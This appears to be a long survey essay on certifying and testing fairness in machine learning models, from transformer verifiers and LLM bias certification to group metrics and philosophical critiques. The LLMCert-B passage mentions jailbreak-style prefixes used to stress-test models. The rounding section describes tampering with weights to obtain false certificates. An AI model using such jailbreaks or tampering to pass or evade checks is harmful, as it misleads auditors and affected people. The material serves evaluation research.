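The share for "husband" and "wife" is 78%. The last two rows show that the certificates do not cover every gendered pair, or even a simple synonym. The 90% share is also sensitive to rounding, because three of the five failures have a radius of 0.000295. Distances that round to 0.0003 could give shares from 88% to 98%.

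Testing a swap between "male" and "female" takes two runs of the model, one for each word, so it doesn't need the continuous proof. Even 50 alternatives in each of two places take 2,500 runs. The proof becomes worthwhile when many words can change at once, since ten alternatives at each of 20 positions make 10²⁰ sentences, too many to test one by one.

The ball also doesn't account for some of the ways a text can convey gender. Krishna and colleagues give the example of "volleyball", which one analysis associates with women although it isn't on lists of gendered words. They look for such words with a second classifier that predicts gender from the text. Occupations in Chen's sentences can also carry information about gender, but the certificate covers changes to them only within the same tiny radius.

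### Eight blocks and ten

With ten blocks instead of eight, accuracy stayed at 88% but the certified share fell to 12%, or six sentences. The proof may have become looser. Each block has an attention step, which mixes information between words by multiplying quantities that all vary. The zonotope can only approximate this step, which enlarges the set passed to the next block. Alternatively, the deeper network may amplify the small gap between the words and change its prediction. Chen and colleagues count both cases as failures. Running the network on the 44 uncertified sentences with the other sex word would reveal any violations for that swap.

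The certified share depends on training data as well as depth. In a separate experiment on toxic comments, Chen and colleagues trained two three-block networks with identical embedding layers, one of them on additional sentences with many words replaced by synonyms. That network had a certified share of 44%, while the other had zero. Both were 91% accurate.

The paper describes the 50 census sentences as "not seen during model training" but also says that they came from the training set. Networks often give training examples more decisive scores, which would tend to enlarge their radii. The appendix also describes a sample of 20-token sentences, but the example record has 43 words, and "female" is the 22nd. If the verifier cut such records at 20 tokens, their certificates would not cover the word for sex.

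Networks trained without gendered terms were only 82% to 83% accurate, and Chen and colleagues infer from this that gender can play a legitimate role in the prediction. That inference is hard to reconcile with the certificates, which prove that swapping "male" and "female" does not change the prediction for 90% of the sentences. Gendered terms probably improve accuracy for another reason. For example, removing "husband" and "wife" may also remove information about marriage.

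These networks represent each word with eight numbers. Chen and colleagues left out BERT, a 2018 language model whose standard version uses 768, because it is too large for the verifier.

### Estimating a probability for large models

Current general-purpose models are far larger than BERT, and companies often keep the weights secret. The models also produce open-ended text, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore requires similar behaviour on the task rather than identical text.

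Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, replace the proof with an estimate. Their system, LLMCert-B, needs only the ability to send prompts to the model. It starts with a set of prompts that differ only in a demographic term, such as a request to complete a sentence about a male or a female engineer. It then draws a random prefix, puts it before each prompt, and collects the answers. A bias detector marks the set of answers as biased or unbiased. After 50 independent draws, LLMCert-B computes a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

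The interval comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which keeps every value of p, the probability of an unbiased result, under which the observed count would not be too unlikely. If all 50 results are unbiased, the lower end is the p for which p⁵⁰ = 0.025, or about 0.93, so the best interval any model can get from 50 draws is 0.93 to 1.00. Raising the lower end to 0.99 would take about 370 draws, all unbiased.

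(An earlier version, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), considered randomized smoothing but rejected it because the guarantee would apply only to a smoothed model that costs orders of magnitude more to run.)

Chaudhary and colleagues tested nine models on 250 sentences about professions, in which they varied gender, and 48 stereotypes, in which they varied race. One kind of prefix is 100 random tokens. Another is the embedding of a text designed to override the model's safety training, with random noise of up to 2% of the largest embedding value added. The table gives the share of unbiased results without a prefix, then the average interval for each kind of prefix.

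| Model | Professions: no prefix | Random tokens | Embedding noise | Stereotypes: no prefix | Random tokens | Embedding noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.93–1.00 | 97.5% | 0.79–0.96 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.9% | 0.93–1.00 | 0.73–0.89 | 95.4% | 0.85–0.97 | 0.88–0.97 |
| Vicuna 13B | 99.7% | 0.93–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 | 88.7% | 0.71–0.92 | 0.51–0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.30–0.52 | 99.2% | 0.91–1.00 | 0.46–0.73 |
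| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.92–1.00 | – | 100.0% | 0.93–1.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93–1.00 | – | 99.6% | 0.93–1.00 | – |

The closed models have no results for embedding noise because outsiders cannot feed them embeddings directly. With random tokens, every model comes close to the best possible interval on professions, so 50 draws are too few to rank them. Mistral's low figures with embedding noise come mostly from the underlying text, which reduced the model's unbiased share on professions to 41% even without noise.

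The interval bounds the probability that the detector finds no bias, which may differ from the probability that people would find none. For professions, the detector's results matched human judgments in 76% of cases. Refusals also count as unbiased, which helps explain some of the high figures for Claude, Llama and GPT-4. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) points out that existing evaluations may also overstate bias by treating an answer that acknowledges a possible bias as biased itself.

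### A share of the ball or all of it

The method of Chen and colleagues and the noisy prefixes of LLMCert-B both cover a region of embedding space. A certificate from Chen's method applies to every point in the ball, whereas LLMCert-B draws 50 points and estimates how often the answers are unbiased. If 1% of the points led to biased answers, 50 draws would miss all of them about 60% of the time and give an interval of 0.93 to 1.00. That interval would correctly contain the true value of 0.99, even though some points still led to biased answers.

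LASSI also relies on random draws, but its small error probability applies to the claim that every face in the similarity set gets the same label. In LLMCert-B, the 5% error probability applies to the estimated share, which may be well below 100%. LLMCert-B's result also holds only for the stated distribution of prompts. Few users begin a request with 100 random tokens, so even a narrow interval for such prefixes would be weak evidence about ordinary use.

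### Newer models

LLMCert-B's published results cover models from 2024 and earlier. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for such tests and rewrites the bias test in it with 1,000 draws, but its new results for language models concern privacy. These results use a verifier, Beaver, that bounds the probability of a violation over all the answers a model could give to one prompt. Lumos averages these bounds over 50 random prompts. For Qwen-3 4B, the average probability of keeping an email address private was between 0.52 and 0.76. Judging one sampled answer per prompt gave 0.94 to 0.99, partly because that method covers only the model's usual way of choosing words.

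Beaver would need changes to check for bias. It requires a property for which the beginning of an answer can be enough to show a violation, as when an email address appears. Detecting bias between two answers usually requires comparing them in full.

Amazon's *Nova 2 Technical Report* lists a certification method of this kind among its safety evaluations, but Amazon uses it to assess catastrophic risks in conversations, not bias.

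The evidence for bias in recent models comes from tests. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) measures how stereotyped answers change with context, such as whether a scenario is set in 1990 or 2030. It uses about 313,000 answers each from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 54,000 each from six other models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok 4.1. Its confidence intervals describe average effects over the test items. *When Names Change Verdicts*, by Basu and Chakraborty, swaps names and races in 3,000 short cases from ten high-stakes fields and compares the decisions of 11 models.

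*COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee to how a model writes its answer. For each new token, COFT runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with the sensitive words masked. It then blends the two sets of scores, giving the masked copy a weight λ between 0 and 1. It normally picks only from tokens that are likely enough under both the blend and the masked copy. A threshold set on separate texts ensures that these candidates include the text's actual next token with probability at least 1 − α. Across six models, standard measures of bias fell by 30% to 55%.

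This guarantee holds on average over contexts and for one token at a time. If α is 1%, the risks over a 100-token answer add up to 100%, which guarantees nothing about the whole answer. The guarantee also doesn't establish that prompts about a man and a woman lead to the same answer. At λ = 1, both prompts would give every answer the same probability, provided that masking makes them identical, but the model would then use only a prompt without the sensitive words.

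## Certified shares compared with test results and group statistics

A certified share and a tested share limit the same unknown number from opposite sides. Take one model, one definition of the similarity set and one list of people. Let the fair share be the percentage of those people whose whole similarity set gets a single label. Then

certified share ≤ fair share ≤ tested share.

The first inequality holds because a sound verifier never certifies someone whose label changes within the set. The second holds because a person fails a test only if it finds such a change, so everyone in the fair share passes.

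Suppose a verifier certifies 60% of applicants and a test finds no violation for 90%. For the 30% who passed the test but weren't certified, either the proof was too loose or the test missed a violation, and the two figures alone don't show how often each happened. The gap can shrink if a better verifier certifies more applicants or a more thorough test finds more violations. It closes if a complete verifier decides every case, or if the similarity set is finite and the test tries every member.

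The certified share can be far lower than the tested share. When skin tone varied, the ordinary smile classifier that Peychev and colleagues compared with LASSI had a certified share of 0.6% and a tested share of 78.4%. Even a tested share close to 100% is only an upper limit on the share of inputs treated fairly. After ProF's repair, for example, Ma and colleagues found violations for an average of 0.33% of random inputs, so the true share could be lower than 99.67%.

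Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports both limits for a network that recognises objects in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The property is robustness, so a small ball around each photograph replaces the similarity set. The proof covered 46.1% of 10,000 photographs, and attacks found a violation for at least 33.4%, so the true share of robust photographs lies between 46.1% and 66.6%. Murray suspects that much of this 20.5-point gap comes from a loose proof.

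The ordering applies only if both figures describe the same model, sets and people. Statistical certificates such as LASSI's can also violate it slightly, because a few may be wrong.

### Turning a test into a proof

Let t, between 0 and 1, be a person's position along a range of ages or skin tones, and suppose the model approves anyone whose score is above 0:

s(t) = 1 − 5 · max(0, 0.3 − |t − 0.5|)

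The score is 1 when the sensitive attribute is 0 or 1 and falls to −0.5 in the middle, so the model denies everyone whose attribute is between 0.4 and 0.6. Testing only at 0 and 1 finds no violation. Testing at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 also finds none, because the lowest of those four scores is 0.33.

Tests on a grid can prove that the model approves the whole range if there is a proven limit L on how steeply the score can change. On a grid with spacing h that includes both ends, every t lies within h/2 of a tested point, so its score is at most L · h/2 lower than the score there. If every tested score exceeds L · h/2, the model approves the whole range. In the example L is 5, so the grid with spacing 1/3 would need scores above 0.83. The model approves every point on that grid, but not all of the scores are high enough for the proof.

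Replacing the 5 in the formula with 2 raises the lowest score to 0.4, and the model approves everyone. A grid with spacing 0.25 gives scores of 1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 1. Because L is now 2, each score only has to exceed 0.25, so these five runs of the model certify infinitely many values of t. Considering neighbouring points together reduces the number of runs further. Between two tested points with scores a and b, the score cannot fall below (a + b)/2 − L · h/2. With spacing 0.5, this lower limit is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so three runs are enough.

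The limit L itself needs a proof. The steepest slope seen in tests can be too low, since testing only the two ends would give a slope of 0. For a neural network, one can calculate a limit as Murray does, by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. The product usually overstates the true slope, so the grid must be finer. If the proven limit were 20 instead of 2, the simple rule would take 27 runs instead of five. That still takes little compute for one attribute, but five values for each of ten attributes make almost ten million combinations.

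Murray's certifier applies the rule to a single point, requiring the winning label's lead over every other label to exceed L times the radius of the ball. In the example with slope 2, a single test at t = 0.5 would need a score above 1, but the score there is 0.4.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Proofs like these usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. Near 1,000,000 it can represent only multiples of 0.0625, so adding 0.03 to 1,000,000 and then subtracting 1,000,000 gives 0. If an applicant's approval depended on that 0.03, the rounding could reverse the decision.

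Murray looked for false certificates from an earlier certifier that computes in exact fractions and comes with a formal proof of correctness. Murray found some for all three image networks searched, but only at radii of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. A search among ordinary images refuted none of the certificates at the radii researchers normally use.

The result was different when Murray tampered with the weights. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, he added 1,000,000 to every neuron of the last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel the addition. The two changes almost completely cancel in exact arithmetic, but on a computer the huge values introduce rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. The network was still 98.3% accurate, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search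 found an image within the certified radius that got a different label. Similar tampering produced at least 204 false certificates for a network that recognises clothing and 370 for the CIFAR-10 network. A company that wants a fairness certificate could tamper with its network in the same way, since it chooses the weights.

Murray requires the lead to exceed L times the radius plus two allowances for rounding, one for the certified input and one to cover all other inputs in the ball. Raising L would not be enough, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. In the grid example with slope 2, the lowest score is 0.15 above the original requirement, so the two allowances would have to total less than 0.15.

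The new check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, but it also lowered the certified share. The last column of the table shows how much of that loss Murray recovered by running the same network in a 64-bit format to measure its rounding errors.

| Data | Exact arithmetic | Rounding included | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
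| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle collisions (tabular) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss grows with the size of the inputs relative to the certified radius, which is why it is greatest on CIFAR-10. A fairness certificate that lets age vary over its whole range covers a much longer distance, so rounding should account for a smaller part of the required lead, but Murray tested only robustness.

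### Identical treatment and unequal rates

Approval rates can differ between groups even when the fair share is 100%, as the earlier example of two credit clusters showed. Suppose a bank approves everyone with an income above 30,000, whatever their sex. If 60% of men and 30% of women earn more than that, the bank approves men at twice the rate of women.

Approval rates can also be equal when the fair share is 0%. If half the men and half the women who apply to a bank live north of a river, and the bank approves only men from the north and women from the south, both sexes have a 50% approval rate, but changing any applicant's sex would change the decision.

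New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion, relies on group statistics. Under rules the city adopted in 2023, auditors calculate an impact ratio for each category by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected category. The categories are based on sex and on race or ethnicity. If an employer used the two rules above, the impact ratio for women would be 0.5 under the income rule and 1 under the river rule.

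Some certificates also concern groups. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing*, certify that a shared classifier's predictions stay close to those of classifiers trained separately on each group. Their certificate does not guarantee that an individual's prediction stays the same when their group changes.

### Measuring dependence on a continuous attribute

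Impact ratios require categories, and a continuous attribute has none. A dataset typically contains at most one person of any exact age, which is too few to estimate an approval rate. Auditors can divide ages into bands, but the result can depend on the bands they choose. Suppose people are spread evenly over t from 0 to 1, and the bank uses the first score above to decide their loans, so it denies only those with t between 0.4 and 0.6. If auditors use two bands that meet at 0.5, both have an approval rate of 80%, but if they use five equal bands, the middle band has a rate of 0% and the others have 100%.

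Ordinary correlation does not detect the pattern either. It measures whether approval tends to rise or fall with t, and here the two halves of the range cancel out. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, proposed using maximal correlation instead, which is the highest correlation obtainable by applying any function to each variable. It is 0 only if the variables are independent, and it is 1 if one strictly determines the other, as *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) explains. In the example, a function that maps the middle of the range to 0 and the rest to 1 reproduces the decisions exactly, so the maximal correlation is 1.

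The measure would still be 1 if the band of denied people were only 0.01 wide, so it doesn't show how many people the dependence affects. It is also hard to estimate. If no two people in a dataset have the same age, some function of age fits their decisions perfectly, even when age plays no role. Estimating the measure therefore requires restricting which functions are allowed, and the result depends on the restriction. Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, consider the measure valuable but criticise its semantics, interpretability and robustness, and propose indicators to complement it.

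Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, wanted a measure that is easier to compute. Theirs compares the average prediction at each value of the sensitive attribute S with the overall average, then averages the absolute differences:

GDP = E_S | E[g(X) | S] − E[g(X)] |

Here g(X) is the prediction and E is an average. In the example, 80% of people have an approval rate 0.2 above the overall rate, and 20% have one that is 0.8 below it, so the measure is 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.32. If the bank denied everyone in a band only 0.01 wide and no one else, the measure would be about 0.02. An average over ages can therefore hide severe treatment of a small group. To estimate the approval rate at one age from data, one averages over people of similar ages and gives more weight to the closest.

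Comparing groups' average codes isn't enough if a data producer passes the codes to a consumer, as in LCIFR. Suppose all 20-year-olds have the code 0.5, while half of the 60-year-olds have 0 and the other half have 1. Both groups average 0.5, but a consumer who approves codes above 0.75 would approve half of the 60-year-olds and none of the 20-year-olds.

*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025) therefore compares whole distributions of codes. It uses an integral probability metric, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the average of any function from a chosen family. Its measure, EIPM, applies this metric to the codes at each age and the codes of everyone, then averages the results over all ages. If the family includes every classifier the consumer might use, the GDP of the consumer's predictions is at most the EIPM.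 If the family only approximates each classifier to within κ, the GDP is at most EIPM + 2κ.

The producer has to estimate EIPM from data. The estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of people, if the amount of smoothing over age is well chosen and the family of functions is simple enough. Halving the error therefore takes between five and six times as much data. The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so a producer can't use it to calculate how large the error might be for a particular dataset.

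### Letting the data choose the groups

A single number for the whole population doesn't show who is worse off. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, address this with FairGroups, a method that searches for the bands that differ most. For a chosen number of bands, it maximises

Σ P(band) · (approval rate in the band − overall approval rate)²

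In the example, three bands with borders at 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.8 · 0.2² + 0.2 · 0.8² = 0.16, while two bands that meet at 0.5 give 0. Each band is weighted by P(band), its share of the population, so tiny bands don't dominate the result. With this weighting, separating out 1% of people whose approval rate is 50 points lower counts about as much as splitting the population into halves whose approval rates differ by 10 points.

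Shilova and colleagues tested FairGroups on 84,602 photographs of women from CelebA. Their network predicted the dataset's "attractive" label, which they chose for illustration because its bias is well known. A proprietary algorithm estimated each woman's skin tone as a colour. A standard division into four groups by lightness and hue revealed one disadvantaged group. FairGroups also used four groups but found two disadvantaged ones. In the second of these, the rate of positive predictions was almost 20 percentage points below average, although the standard group in the same part of the colour range was close to average.

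Because the method selects groups for their differences, chance can exaggerate those differences. On a second collection of 26,906 photographs, the CelebA groups scored 0.102 on the formula above, nearly as high as groups fitted to the new collection (0.105). This suggests that chance exaggerated the differences only slightly, though the predictions for both collections came from the same models.

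Shilova and colleagues also corrected the network by adjusting its scores separately in each such group. With six groups along a one-dimensional scale of skin tone, the maximal correlation between prediction and skin tone fell from 0.126 to 0.039, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.1%. With the six standard groups of the Fitzpatrick scale, a common classification of skin tones, the correlation fell only to 0.095. The adjustment requires each person's skin tone and can change abruptly at the border between two groups, so it can improve a group statistic while making individual scores more sensitive to skin tone.

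### Slopes along causal paths

Approval rates alone don't show whether a difference between groups has a legitimate cause. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) uses a diagram whose arrows show what influences what, and someone has to decide which paths are acceptable. In the paper's example, a model predicts whether an offender will reoffend. Age is allowed to influence the prediction through the number of prior offences, but not directly.

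Earlier causal definitions compared pairs of values, which is laborious for age because even the 73 whole-year ages from 18 to 90 form 2,628 pairs. Edström and colleagues use slopes instead. They multiply the slopes of all the arrows along a forbidden path and require the product to be 0 for every possible person. For the direct path from age to the prediction, the score must therefore stay the same when age changes and everything else is fixed, which is the strict definition of individual fairness applied to a score over the whole input space.

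On allowed paths, the prediction must have the same slope as the real outcome, to prevent the network from using other features as proxies for the protected attribute. In one simulation, the true outcome was −1 times the protected attribute plus 1 times each of two correlated features, plus noise. When the network was trained not to use the protected attribute, the weights of the other two features fell from about 1 to about 0.5, as the network recovered part of the attribute's influence through them.

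If the forbidden path is direct, both conditions can hold only when the allowed feature has the same effect at every value of the protected attribute. Suppose one more prior offence raises the risk of reoffending by 10 percentage points at age 20 and by 2 points at age 60. A prediction that ignores age cannot match both increases. When the conditions conflict in this way, the training method of Edström and colleagues lets the user decide how much weight to give each one.

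One experiment used the Compas data, treating age as continuous and also forbidding direct effects of race and sex. With a high weight on both conditions, the method matched the allowed slopes much better than the other constrained methods did, but left slightly more influence on the forbidden paths. It penalises slopes only at the records in the data, so it proves nothing about the inputs between them. In the example with the denied middle band, the slope is 0 at both ends of the range.

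### Both kinds of fairness as stability

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) covers both individual and group fairness with one definition. A predictor is ε-stable if no change of a specified type shifts its predictions by more than ε.

For individual fairness, the change moves a person by a distance of at most ρ. Requiring that the prediction shift by no more than L · ρ, for every ρ, is equivalent to the Lipschitz condition with constant L. For group fairness, the change alters the make-up of the population. If two groups have approval rates r₀ and r₁, and the second makes up a proportion π of the population, the overall approval rate is

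r₀ + π · (r₁ − r₀)

With group rates of 80% and 40%, the overall rate falls linearly from 80% to 40% as π rises from 0 to 1. The line's steepness, 0.4, equals the gap between the groups, so a flat line means statistical parity. Changing the mix only among people whose true outcome is positive gives another group measure, equal opportunity, which compares how often the model correctly gives those people a positive prediction in each group.

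Both kinds of fairness limit a slope, but individual fairness varies one applicant's sex, while group fairness varies the proportion of women in the population. Under the bank's income rule, changing one applicant's sex has no effect, but replacing a population of men with a population of women lowers the approval rate from 60% to 30%. Under the river rule, changing one applicant's sex reverses the decision, but changing the proportion of women has no effect.

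Taturyan and colleagues work with two groups. For a continuous attribute such as age, the population could be shifted towards particular ages. The overall approval rate could then change by at most the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates at any age. In the example with the denied middle band, that difference is 1, while GDP is 0.32.

This view is useful when a model is used on a new population. Under the income rule, the bank approves 45% of applicants if 50% of them are women, but 36% if 80% are women. Taturyan and colleagues propose a training method, STABLE, that keeps the overall rate close to a target regardless of the group proportions. It combines many simple models, most of them trained on versions of the data with different proportions of each group.

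Taturyan and colleagues trained their method on survey data from California and tested it in 11 other states with different racial compositions. Its approval rates stayed closer to the target than competing methods' rates did, but still varied somewhat because the states differ in more than their racial mix. On the Adult data, it lost more accuracy than its competitors when the parity requirement was strict. The guarantee assumes that people within each group stay the same and only the group proportions change. Taturyan and colleagues leave a corresponding method for individual fairness to future work because the two need structurally different techniques.

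## Who counts as similar: objections to the sets that are certified

A certificate covers only the chosen similarity set, and a different choice can change the result greatly. Peychev and colleagues computed the attribute vector for skin tone in several ways. Ordinary smile classifiers were certified for 0.6% of inputs with one vector, 34.0% with another and 89.0% with a third, although their accuracy was about 86% each time.

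### Three directions for skin tone

The vector that gave 0.6% is LASSI's usual one, the difference between two average codes. It includes everything that tends to differ between pale faces and the rest. Suppose a code had only two numbers, for skin tone and smile, with averages of (2, 1) for pale faces and (0, 0) for the others. The vector would be (2, 1), so moving a face's code along it would make the face paler and also make it start to smile.

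The 34.0% figure uses a vector perpendicular to the decision boundary of a linear classifier trained to predict the label from the code. If the classifier in the example separates the groups by the first number alone, the vector is (1, 0) and the smile stays the same. The 89.0% figure comes from a method that also corrects for correlation between the sensitive attribute and the target, here smiling. This method averages the differences between each training image's code and an altered code.

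The range settings also differ. The difference of averages has a length of 11.5 and ε = 1, so its segment extends 11.5 in each direction. The perpendicular vector has a length of 1 and ε = 10, so its segment extends 10. The corrected vector has ε = 1, but Peychev and colleagues do not give its length, and a short segment may explain part of its high certified share. Length cannot fully explain the difference between the other two vectors, because for age the perpendicular segment is longer (10 against 7.8), yet the ordinary model's certified share is much higher with it.

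| What varies | Difference of averages | Perpendicular to the boundary | Corrected for correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 0.6% | 34.0% | 89.0% |
| Age | 38.2% | 73.1% | 95.1% |
| Blond hair | 3.4% | 71.4% | 90.8% |
| Heavy makeup | 0.4% | 11.5% | 92.8% |

These figures don't show which vector is right. If the difference of averages also changes the smile, a smile classifier should sometimes change its answer along that vector, so some of the missing certificates wouldn't indicate unfairness. The perpendicular vector changes the linear classifier's score fastest, but it may do so with only a slight change in visible skin tone. A high share of certificates could then mean that the set hardly varies the attribute. Checking this would require looking at the decoded faces, but the paper's sample faces all come from the difference of averages.

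LASSI certifies 98% to 99% of people with each of the three vectors, but its advantage over the ordinary model for skin tone shrinks from 97 percentage points with the first vector to 65 with the second and 10 with the third. A company using the ordinary model could raise its certified share from 0.6% to 89%, without changing the model, by choosing the vector after seeing the results.

### Similar treatment that is still unfair

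Decisions can be unfair even when the set is well chosen. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, imagines an admissions system that rejects everyone. It treats similar people alike, but applicants who would have done well can rightly complain that it was unfair to them. In another of his cases, the designers of a risk assessment system add the same large amount to every defendant's score for risk of reoffending. This doesn't change the difference between any two defendants' scores, so a certificate that limits that difference would remain valid.

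One reply is that such systems are unjust or harmful but not unfair. Fleisher answers that fairness usually concerns whether one can justify a person's treatment to them, and that a notion of fairness that permits these cases would do little to make machine learning more ethical. He concludes that violating individual fairness is evidence of unfairness, while satisfying it is only evidence of fairness that other findings can override.

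He also argues that a similarity measure depends on earlier moral judgments. One university's model favours white applicants because it learned from past admissions, and racism on campus and in the job market makes race a good predictor of success there. Another university's model adds points to Black applicants' test scores to offset bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each model satisfies individual fairness under a suitably chosen distance. The idea of similarity gives no reason to prefer the second distance to the first, so whoever chooses must already have a view about which use of race is fair.

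Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then raises her test score from 1300 to 1320, and the committee still can't decide. If being undecided means that two applicants are equally far from an ideal student, Claire's distance must equal Bridget's both before and after the new score. But the new score brought Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of distances fits all of these judgments.

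This argument matters less for certificates than the others do. A distance that put the three at 0.30, 0.30 and 0.29 would be close enough to the committee's view for a requirement with a tolerance. Many certificates also use no distance, only a yes-or-no rule about who belongs in the set.

### Asking people who is similar

Several researchers have tried to obtain the distance from human judgments. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) relies on a "human fairness arbiter", a qualified and fair-minded person who judges how similar people are. To limit the number of questions, the method uses distances from a few representative people. If one applicant is 0.2 from a representative and another is 0.7 away, the two applicants must be at least 0.5 apart. Setting their distance to 0.5 can make the fairness requirement too strict but never too lax. To cover people the arbiter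 has not seen, Ilvento assumes that a program can learn from examples whether someone's distance from a representative exceeds a threshold.

Wang, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues (2019) collected people's judgments about Compas cases and fitted distances to those judgments, assuming that they express each person's own standard of fairness. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) continues this work with Bradley-Terry models, which infer scores from choices between pairs.

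Fleisher doubts that human judgments are a safe basis for deciding who counts as similar. Averaging the judgments of many arbiters removes random errors but not a shared bias. If every arbiter overstates the distance between a man and a woman with the same record by 0.1, the average of 10,000 arbiters will overstate it by 0.1 too, and a model could then treat the two differently and still pass. He recommends checking the result against group statistics, which can reveal a bias that nobody noticed in individual cases. He doesn't reject human judgment, which moral philosophy also depends on.

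*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) presents two methods, FACE and EXPLORE, for learning a fairness metric before fair training begins. The methods can learn from human feedback, groups of examples picked as similar, or handmade variants of an example. Yurochkin and Sun use this approach in SenSeI, their method for training individually fair models. To train a detector of toxic comments, they replace a word such as "gay" in "Some people are gay" with "straight" or another of 50 identity terms. They treat any difference between the numerical codes of these versions as irrelevant, so they use a distance that ignores movement along the main directions in which the codes differ. For professional biographies, they swap male and female pronouns. For the Adult data, the distance ignores race, gender and the combination of features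 that best predicts gender.

The distance therefore depends on the list of swaps, and the list can be wrong. People use some identity terms as insults, so replacing one can change whether a comment is toxic. Even if the list is accepted, SenSeI's predictions were the same for all 50 terms in only 77.3% of test comments, compared with 62.1% for ordinary training, and balanced accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.1%. For the biographies, the pronoun swap left the predicted occupation unchanged in 97.7% of cases, up from 94.2%, with no loss of accuracy.

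Yurochkin and Sun call their models certifiably fair, but their guarantee limits only an average change in output, as does the distributional bound of Wicker and colleagues. Checking their guarantee also requires finding the worst change for each person. For a neural network, a gradient search may miss that change, and the computed average would then be too low.

### Changing sex and nothing else

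Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, question whether sex can vary while everything else stays fixed. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Admission rates within departments were roughly equal, and the overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. A common causal analysis holds the department fixed, changes only the applicant's sex, and counts any remaining effect as discrimination.

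That analysis assumes modularity, meaning that one can alter a single link between cause and effect without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann challenge this assumption by comparing sex with religion. If all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a temple, it would make little sense to say that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and had the same effects. Sunday Mass is part of what Catholicism is, rather than an effect of a separate Catholic trait. In the same way, they argue, the expectation that men study mathematics is part of what sex means as a social category.

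They support this by asking what makes sex discrimination a special kind of wrong. If an admissions officer rejected people for having attached earlobes, that would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would resemble sex discrimination only in a society that treated earlobes as a sign of who is suited to which subjects and careers. If such social patterns are what make the category matter, an analysis that removes them also removes the reason for concern.

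A certificate over the strict similarity set is an especially clear case of what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticise, since it changes only the sex field. The proof is still correct. A verifier can change a field in a record whatever the field means, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can imagine altering a single feature of one person. They object to inferring "the model does not discriminate by sex" from "the prediction ignores this field". They instead propose diagrams of what makes up a social category, as a basis for debating which treatment is wrong. Such a diagram does not by itself give a verifier a set to check.

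The same caution applies to photographs. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) reports Kohler-Hausmann's point that treating race as skin type alone misrepresents it. Certifying that a prediction stays the same as skin tone varies therefore doesn't certify that it stays the same as race varies. LASSI's vector for race in FairFace has the opposite problem, because it can change facial features, hair and lighting along with skin tone.

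### Letting the effects vary too

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) drops the requirement that everything else stay fixed when the sensitive attribute changes. A prediction is counterfactually fair if its distribution would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with all the consequences of that difference. The calculation uses a causal model to infer the person's background factors from their record, then changes the sensitive attribute and recomputes every feature that depends on it.

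In one of their examples, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than others. Let A be 1 for this group and 0 for everyone else, let U be aggressiveness, and let the preference for red be X = U + A. A driver with A = 1 and X = 1.5 has U = 0.5, so the same driver with A = 0 would have X = 0.5. A price based on X alone is unfair because it would fall from 1.5 to 0.5 with this change in A. A price based on X − A, which equals U, would stay at 0.5.

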